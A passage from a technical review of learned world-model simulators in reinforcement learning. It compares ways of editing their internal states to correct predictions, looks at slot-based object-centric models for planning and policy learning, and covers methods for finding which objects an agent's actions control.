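Using DreamerV3 on Crafter, Yao and colleagues tested whether the content of the reference matters by taking it from real screens that were eight steps out of date. The immediate gain fell from 2.71 to −0.48 and the sustained gain from 1.24 to 0.42. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the reference showing the right scene, though about a third of the sustained gain remained with the outdated screens.

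### Editors that have to work out the correction

The ten fitted editors don't receive the reference activations during the test. They can use a description of the real screen at the moment of the edit, such as the position and angle of the cart and pole, and must change the activations so that the prediction matches it. The simplest always adds the average correction from its training examples. Others work backwards from a probe, or predict the correction with a regression or a small neural network. One adapts Liu and Chen's method of editing along a few directions, and another adapts distributed alignment search. The LoReFT editor learns a few directions, and how far to move along each, by minimising the pixel error of the edited screen.

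The reference edit beat the best fitted editor in eight of nine combinations. For DIAMOND on Crafter, the reference edit gained 15.23 points immediately and 10.76 over the next eight steps, while no fitted editor gained more than 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. For STORM on Crafter, the reference edit's lead could be due to chance. Many of the fitted editors' gains were also too small to distinguish from zero.

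These editors had only 15 to 36 training events per task. Their weak results show that the right correction is hard to infer from so few examples, but are little evidence of what an editor with thousands of examples could do.

The exception is DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where LoReFT had a sustained gain of 3.22 points and the reference edit had 0.92. The difference held for all three sets of random numbers. A random edit of the same size as LoReFT's gained 0.24, and the reference edit rescaled to that size gained 1.18, so the direction LoReFT had learned was useful.

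But LoReFT was probably not setting the pole to the requested position. Yao and colleagues also tested the editors with a request to leave the predicted scene unchanged, and LoReFT's gain was again 3.22. It seems to have learned a general correction for DreamerV3's errors on Cartpole, which it applies whatever the request. Such a correction is useful for repairing predictions but not for controlling a variable.

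The effects of some probe-based editors did depend on the request. In STORM on Crafter, one gained 2.06 points when the request was for the real scene and 0.31 when it was for no change. In DIAMOND on CoinRun, another gained 2.25 points for the real scene and lost 1.11 for no change. These effects are modest, but they are better evidence of control than LoReFT's larger gain.

### Size, direction and new scenes

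An edit can fail because it is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. To separate the two causes, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference edit to the size of a fitted one. For DIAMOND on Crafter, this reduced the reference edit's sustained gain from 10.76 to 0.48, not far above LoReFT's 0.18, so even the right direction achieves little at that size. For STORM on Cartpole, the reference edit gained 10.02 at LoReFT's size, while LoReFT gained only 0.59 because its edit pointed in the wrong direction.

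Making a fitted edit larger does not reliably improve it. For DIAMOND on Crafter, enlarging a LoReFT variant's edit to the reference's size lowered its gain from 0.24 to −3.39. The original edit was too small and also in a poor direction, and its small size had limited the damage.

The editors also transferred poorly to new scenes. Of the 90 combinations of editor, simulator and task, 68 had a lower sustained gain on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, and in 25 the gain went from positive to negative. For one probe-based editor for DIAMOND on Crafter, it fell from +4.63 to −1.06. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers had chosen each editor's settings by its validation results, and Crafter had only six validation events. But so many reversals still suggest that many of the editors had learned corrections specific to a few scenes.

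### What carries the effect forward

Yao and colleagues tested how an edit reaches later predictions. They applied the edit at step 0, then at step 1 reset one part of the simulator's state to its value in the unedited run. If the average gain over steps 9 to 24 disappears, that part was carrying the effect.

| Simulator, task and edit | No reset | Newest picture or sample reset | Older pictures or memory reset |
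|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter, reference | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole, LoReFT | 4.75 | 4.74 | 0.20 |
| STORM, Cartpole, reference | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, almost all of an edit's effect passes through the newest frame. On Cartpole, resetting that frame made later predictions worse than with no edit (−1.20). This is probably because DIAMOND has to infer movement from consecutive frames, and a mix of edited and unedited frames implies a movement that never happened.

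The result for DreamerV3 follows fairly directly from its equations. The edited sample z₀ helps determine h₁, and the network then predicts z₁ from h₁, so resetting z₁ leaves the change in h₁. STORM can carry an edit forward by two routes, since the newest sample feeds the next prediction and the cache keeps a record of the edited sample.

Resetting one part mixes two runs in a way that might not occur naturally, and this alone could change the predictions. As a control, the researchers repeated the resets after random edits of equal size in three of the nine combinations. The reset had a clearly different effect after the real edit than after the random one in five of twelve comparisons, including those for DreamerV3's memory and for both parts of STORM's state on Cartpole after the reference edit. The evidence for the other combinations is weaker.

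On Cartpole, DreamerV3's recurrent state carries the lasting effect of an edit. Vakalis could not read the current value of a task variable from this state with a linear probe. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different, but they suggest that the part of a simulator where a variable is easiest to read may not be the part that preserves an edit to it.

Liu and Chen edited velocity in their simulator of two colliding discs. In a linear approximation of the simulator's next step, less than 3% of the effect's strength stayed within the four edited directions, and the rest moved into other parts of the hidden state. The disc still followed the intended path, so an experimenter who checked only those four directions after one step might wrongly conclude that the edit had vanished.

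### Training an editor on later steps

LoReFT learns from the edited screen alone, although a lasting edit also has to improve the screens after it. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, on the average error over the next four screens:

L = ¼ Σ ‖ôₜ₊ₖ − oₜ₊ₖ‖², with k running from 1 to 4.

Here ô is the predicted screen after the edit and o is the real screen. Only the editor is trained, while the simulator's weights stay fixed.

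The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24. On CoinRun, the same change lowered the gain from 0.39 to -1.17, and the edited screen itself, which no term in the new loss protects, became 8.67 points worse.

Across the nine combinations, Delayed LoReFT beat the original in three for the immediate gain, five for the sustained gain and six for the gain over steps 17 to 24. Yao and colleagues attribute this progression to training on later steps, which they think makes edits last. The trend fits that explanation, but if the two versions were equally good, the delayed one would still win at least six of nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. In two of its six wins, it only reduced or removed a loss. On Cartpole, its gains in all three simulators were the same when the request was for no change, so it too seems to apply a general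 correction there.

Liu and Chen's velocity edits, which an experimenter can choose freely, had several advantages over these editors. Their simulator received coordinates instead of pictures and had trained on trajectories with similar velocity changes, and they used 1,024 examples to find the directions. The same four directions also worked in about 90% of test cases that changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, which Liu and Chen had not done when fitting the edit. The poor results in the picture-based simulators may therefore reflect how the simulators and editors were trained as much as any general tendency for edits to fade.

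### Whether an agent would choose differently

Yao and colleagues fixed the actions in advance, so no agent could respond to the edited predictions. Their study shows that later screens can become more accurate, but it does not show that an agent planning inside the simulator would choose a different or better move.

DreamerV3's predictions affect its actions indirectly, through training. Hafner and colleagues train its actor, the network that chooses actions, on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. During the real game, the actor uses the current hₜ and zₜ without looking ahead, and STORM's actor works in much the same way. An edit to the current state could therefore change the next action even if the edit disappeared at the first prediction step. How long it lasts matters when the actor is learning from imagined games, or when a planner runs the simulator before each move.

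More accurate pictures need not lead to better choices either. Correcting distant terrain may not affect the next move, while moving a ball by a few pixels could decide it. Conversely, the extra loss term for the ball that Lu and colleagues used in Pong led to better policies in Simulus, although the simulator's generated sequences had not clearly improved.

A direct test would start an agent from the untouched state, the edited state and a state computed from the real scene. If the edit gives the agent the information it needs, its choices from the edited state should match its choices from the real scene's state more often than its choices from the untouched state do.

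## Object-centric models: networks built with one vector per object

The designers of an ordinary simulator don't specify where it stores the ball's position, so researchers have to search for it. Object-centric models have a fixed set of vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to describe one object. If this worked perfectly, researchers would know in advance which slot describes the ball. They would still have to find which direction in that slot's vector represents the ball's height, and test whether changing the vector along that direction changes the agent's plan.

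### How slot attention divides an image

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) uses a typical version, which works as follows.

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per location, and adds information about where each location is.
2. Each slot starts from its own learned vector, which is the same for every image.
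3. At each location n, the network computes a score s_nk for how well the features match slot k. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into weights: A_nk = exp(s_nk) / Σ_j exp(s_nj).
4. Each slot collects a weighted average of the features v_n from all locations: u_k = Σ_n A_nk v_n / Σ_n A_nk.
5. A small recurrent network combines u_k with the slot's old value to produce its new value. Steps 3 to 5 run three times.

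The slots compete in step 3. The weights at each location add up to 1, so one slot can gain a larger share of a location only if others lose some of theirs. If a location on the ball scores 3 for slot A and 1 for slot B, A gets 88% of it and B gets 12%. The update then makes A more similar to the ball, which usually raises its score there in the next round. The final weights form a soft mask showing which part of the image each slot covers.

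These steps don't define an object, so the training objective has to encourage slots to match objects. Usually the network has to reconstruct the image, or a pretrained vision network's features of it, from the slots. Donninelli and Panizon instead train the network to predict how the scene will change after an action. An extra term in the objective encourages each slot to cover similar content in every frame.

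### Predicting the next slots

A slot-based world model, in the predictive sense, takes the current slots and an action and outputs the next slots. Donninelli and Panizon's predictor is a transformer with two alternating kinds of attention. One exchanges information among the slots and the action at a given moment, so a robot's slot can affect the slot of the block it is pushing. The other connects each slot to its own past. The predictor outputs a change and adds it to the latest slots:

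Ŝₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + ΔSₜ.

The system forecasts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as input. To plan, it encodes an image of the goal as slots S_g, samples many action sequences, and repeatedly refines those whose predicted final slots Ŝ are closest to S_g, as measured by ‖Ŝ − S_g‖². *Slot-MPC* (2026) also compares predicted slots with goal slots, but improves the actions by gradient descent. Its latent state is 99% smaller than that of DINO-WM, which represents the image by patches instead of slots.

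### Split, merged and swapped objects

Slots often fail to match objects. An object may be split between two slots, or share a slot with another object or the background. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) reports both faults in the encoder VideoSAUR on PushT, a task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block into a target position. A newer encoder, SlotContrast, put the pusher and the block in separate slots, but in a task with a robot arm it put the arm and its shadow in the same slot.

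Slots can also swap objects between frames, so that slot 2 holds the pusher in one frame and the block in the next. A planner that compares slot 2 with the goal's slot 2 would then measure a large distance even if the scene matched the goal exactly. To reduce swapping, some systems start each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, and SlotContrast's training rewards consistency between frames. With VideoSAUR, Nazirjonov and colleagues had to find the best match between predicted and goal slots at every planning step.

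Two common measures compare the slots' masks with the true outlines of the objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) ignores the background. It counts the pairs of object pixels that both the true outlines and the slots group together, then rescales the count:

(count − expected count) / (maximum count − expected count).

Random grouping scores about 0 and perfect grouping scores 1. The mean best overlap (mBO) takes the slot mask that best fits each object, divides the area the mask and object share by the total area they cover, and averages the results. The measures give the following scores for two objects of 100 pixels each.

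| Slots | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One exact slot per object | 1 | 1 |
| One object split evenly between two slots | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one slot | 0 | 0.5 |
| One slot per object, each with 100 extra background pixels | 1 | 0.5 |

Nazirjonov and colleagues apply both measures to whole videos rather than single frames, so swaps lower the scores too.

### Better slots and better plans

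Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether cleaner slots lead to better plans by saving the SlotContrast encoder at several stages of its training, training the same kind of predictor on each version, and running the same planner. On PushT, planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO, and levelled off once the slots were good. On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it levelled off much earlier. The quality scores there depend mostly on the large arm and very little on the small cube that matters for the task. A random policy also succeeds 48% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement.

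The correlation doesn't show that separating the objects caused the improvement. An encoder trained for longer probably also represents positions and angles more accurately, which alone could help the planner. VideoSAUR's visibly bad slots still gave 74.7% success on PushT, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. In one of Donninelli and Panizon's tests, leaving out the term for consistent content made the masks overlap more, but success fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. A planner that compares all the slots at once can apparently do well as long as the information is in some slot.

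Donninelli and Panizon also compared their model with published results for models without slots. LeWorldModel and its variant Sub-JEPA represent the whole image as one vector. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column is the average over these two tasks and two easier ones.

| Model | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
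| Sub-JEPA | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| Slots trained by reconstruction | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| GOLeWM, planning with one summary vector | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both planners use the same trained encoder, and slots have a clear advantage there. But slots trained by reconstruction did worse than two of the three models without slots, so using slots does not guarantee better results.

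Slots are also supposed to help when the scene looks different from the training data. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours of objects in PushT, their slot model kept the highest success rate and LeWorldModel's collapsed. DINO-WM, which has no slots, also held up fairly well. It and the slot model both use features from a pretrained vision network, which is probably the main reason they were robust. No model coped with new object shapes, which change how the objects move on contact.

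### Training a policy on object vectors

The planners above choose actions by trying them out in the model. Training a policy on object vectors has worked less reliably. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built DLPWM, which gives each object separate numbers for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. On a task where a robot arm must lift a cube, DLPWM reconstructed the scene about as well as DreamerV3, which has no object vectors, and did slightly better on a measure of perceived difference (0.038 compared with 0.050; lower is better). But the policies trained on DLPWM did worse than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

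Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 moments of contact between the arm and the cube. The numbers for the objects' position, size and appearance started to change about ten frames before contact, when the arm was near the cube but not yet touching it. The policy may therefore have received misleading information just when it had to grasp. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers suggest smoothing the object vectors over time, which would test it, but they did not try this, and they trained each model only twice. The finding also matters for editing, because a number that changes whenever another object comes near does not describe one object alone.

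Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) had more success in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. In eight first-person tasks where a robot moves among obstacles, their slot-based agent scored 12.38 on average, against 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, a transformer world model without slots. To find the source of the gain, they removed parts of the agent in two of the tasks. Using slots only in the world model improved marginally on TWM. Much more of the gain came from policy and value networks that process each slot separately, and from a learned score for how relevant each slot is to the decision. In this agent, slots seem to help more with choosing which parts of the scene to act on than with predicting the scene.

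### Tree search over slots

A MuZero-style search can also run on slots. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) replaces the latent state of EfficientZeroV2, a descendant of MuZero, with slots from a frozen encoder. A graph network predicts each slot's next value from its current value, the action and messages from all the other slots. On two tasks, touching a target object with a robot finger and lifting a block, the agent did about as well as EfficientZeroV2.

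*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested a later system, COMET, on eight tasks. COMET combines the action with each slot separately, because passing the action through a single vector had worked poorly. The baselines included UniZero, which uses a similar search without slots, and OCDreamer, which learns a policy from slots without tree search. COMET had the highest average score early in training. It did best on tasks that require comparing objects to find the right one, and roughly matched the baselines in a shooting game and an object-pushing task.

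OCDreamer did better than COMET at lifting a block and pushing a cube. COMET's encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot, which probably hurt its search. The encoder was trained on random play and then frozen, so the agent could not correct this fault as it learned the task.

Both papers evaluate the search by the agent's performance, which doesn't show whether the search depends on a particular slot. An experimenter could test this by changing one object's slot at the root of the search tree, as proposed for MuZero.

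### AXIOM: object variables by design

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent whose designers chose its object variables themselves. The agent uses no neural networks. It describes each object by two coordinates, three colour values, a width and a height, and assigns it a type. It matches each pixel to the object whose position and colour explain it best, and adds a new object when no existing one fits.

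To predict movement, AXIOM learns a shared set of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left. Each one is a linear rule,

xₜ₊₁ = D xₜ + b,

where x holds the object's values, and D and b are specific to the motion. The choice of rule depends on the object's type, the nearest other object and the action, which is how AXIOM accounts for a ball bouncing off a paddle. It plans by simulating many action sequences with these rules.

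The researchers built ten simple games with single-coloured shapes and gave each agent only 10,000 steps to learn. The baselines were DreamerV3 and BBF, an agent without a world model. By average total reward, AXIOM did best in six games, tied with the better baseline in two and came last in two. Its largest leads were in Hunt (206, compared with 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3) and Gold (190, compared with −26 and −21). It came last in Cross (−68, compared with −48 and −27) and Drive (−49, compared with −37 and −45), although the paper describes AXIOM as matching or beating the baselines in every game. The researchers designed both AXIOM and the games, so the results may not carry over to other games.

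AXIOM needs no probe. An experimenter could move the ball in its internal state by writing in new coordinates, and the predicted motion would start from there because the rules have no other record of the ball's position. The edit would last until the next screen, when AXIOM computes the position from the pixels again. The paper's experiments changed the game rather than the internal state. When the researchers recoloured objects halfway through, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behave. Its performance recovered faster when it was made to identify the objects by shape alone and assign them their old types.

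This control depends on assumptions that suit simple coloured shapes. The researchers acknowledge building these assumptions in by hand and leave games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work.

### Whether a slot is a controllable variable

Learned slots are harder to edit than AXIOM's coordinates, partly because information about one object can be in several slots. Donninelli and Panizon trained linear probes on each slot of a PushT model. The probe on the slot that covered the pusher predicted the pusher's position with a correlation of 0.999, but the block's position could also be predicted from that slot, with a correlation of 0.873. The pusher spends much of its time near the block, which may account for some of this. The background slot barely changed from frame to frame, yet a probe predicted the block's position from it with a correlation of 0.884.

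If an experimenter replaced only the block's slot, the other slots might still contain the block's old position, and the predictor could use them to restore it. A slot also combines many properties, so replacing it may change the block's angle or colour as well as its position. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly addresses this by dividing each slot into constant properties, such as colour, and changing ones, such as position and velocity.

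Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, tested edits in a slot-based model, but they edited the relations between objects and not the slots themselves. Their scenes contain four moving objects, and springs connect two of the pairs. The model watches 16 frames, locates the objects with slot attention and infers a vector for each pair. From this vector it computes two numbers, α and β, which give the force between the objects at distance d:

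force = αd − β.

Setting both numbers to zero removes the spring. Sood and Lee also changed a spring's length, copied the length of another spring, and added a spring to an unconnected pair. For each edit, they compared the predicted change in the objects' paths with the change in the real simulator. The score is the average cosine between the two changes, where 1 is a perfect edit and edits that had no effect count as zero.

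| Edit | From video | From exact positions | Simple push without the model | Edit to the wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.20 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Change its length | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Copy another spring's length | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Add a spring | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

On a separate set of clips, the scores from video were similar, between 0.19 and 0.37. The edits clearly affect the intended pair, but their accuracy is poor. For a change in length, pushing the objects in the expected direction does almost as well as the model.

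Most of the difficulty is in locating the objects. When artificial noise pushed the position error above about 1.7 pixels, the model's predictions became worse than assuming no forces. The slots' actual error was 3.8 pixels. The model did well with exact positions partly because Sood and Lee gave it the simulator's own rules for movement and the correct form of the force.

The rest of the model can also undo an edit. FORCE avoids this by computing each pair's vector once and keeping it fixed. When Sood and Lee had the model recompute the vector at every step, the edit that removed a spring lost 80% of its score within ten steps. Many slot-based models recompute interactions at every step, so a similar edit to them would probably fade.

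On this evidence, a slot is better described as a place to look for a controllable variable than as the variable itself. It narrows the search to one vector, but the experimenter still has to find the right direction in that vector and check the other slots for copies. GOLeWM would allow a direct test because its planner compares predicted slots with goal slots. An experimenter could replace the block's goal slot with one from a different goal picture, leave the other goal slots unchanged, and check whether the robot pushes the block to the position shown in that picture. If it did, the block's slot would control at least that part of the goal.

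### Finding the object that the agent moves

"Controllable" can also mean that the player's actions move the object. A system can look for such objects by learning to predict the action from two consecutive screens, as Choi and colleagues did for Atari games in 2018. In Pong, the paddle's movement reveals whether the player pressed up or down, so a network trained to predict the action should learn to use the part of the image around the paddle.

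But an object can help predict the action without being moved by it. A good Pong player moves the paddle towards the ball, so the ball's position also helps predict the action. A more reliable method is to start from the same situation, try two different actions and compare the results.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, do this with a simulator. They save its complete state, including its random numbers, and run it once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The difference between the two futures,

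Δz = z(action) − z(reference),

must come from the action, because everything else is the same. The object that changes in the first step is the one the action affects directly, and objects that change later were affected through it.

Resani and Shi's main test is a synthetic system with four objects in a ring, where a push to one object spreads to the next. Three irrelevant variables are strongly correlated with the action during training. The model has to choose which of the seven slots the action enters. When it was only required to choose a single slot, it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. Training it to predict Δz as well did not help, since the model could pass the effect on from any slot to the right object. When they also trained its choice on which slot changed first, it chose the right object in 99.95% of cases.

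The result is strong, but this version of the problem was easy because Resani and Shi gave the model variables that already matched the objects. The model did not have to find objects in a picture or handle split and merged slots. The successful version also used a different setting for how sharply the model chooses a slot, and no control run used the same setting. The model with the lowest prediction error had no mechanism for choosing a slot, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a model has identified the object the action moves.

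The method also needs frequent observations to trace how an effect spreads. In a second system with six objects, Resani and Shi let up to four steps of the chain happen between observations. The F1 score for identifying which object directly affects which fell from 0.999 to 0.337, although the model still found the first object almost every time.

Resani and Shi also trained models from pixels with the same comparison of futures, but these models represent the whole scene with one vector and don't identify objects. On PushT, the comparison reduced the error in the predicted effects of actions by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same images without it. In a robot task where the models were trained from scratch, it improved the predicted effects in most tests but raised the ordinary prediction error by more than 50% in new conditions. That increase disappeared when they added the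 comparison only after ordinary training.
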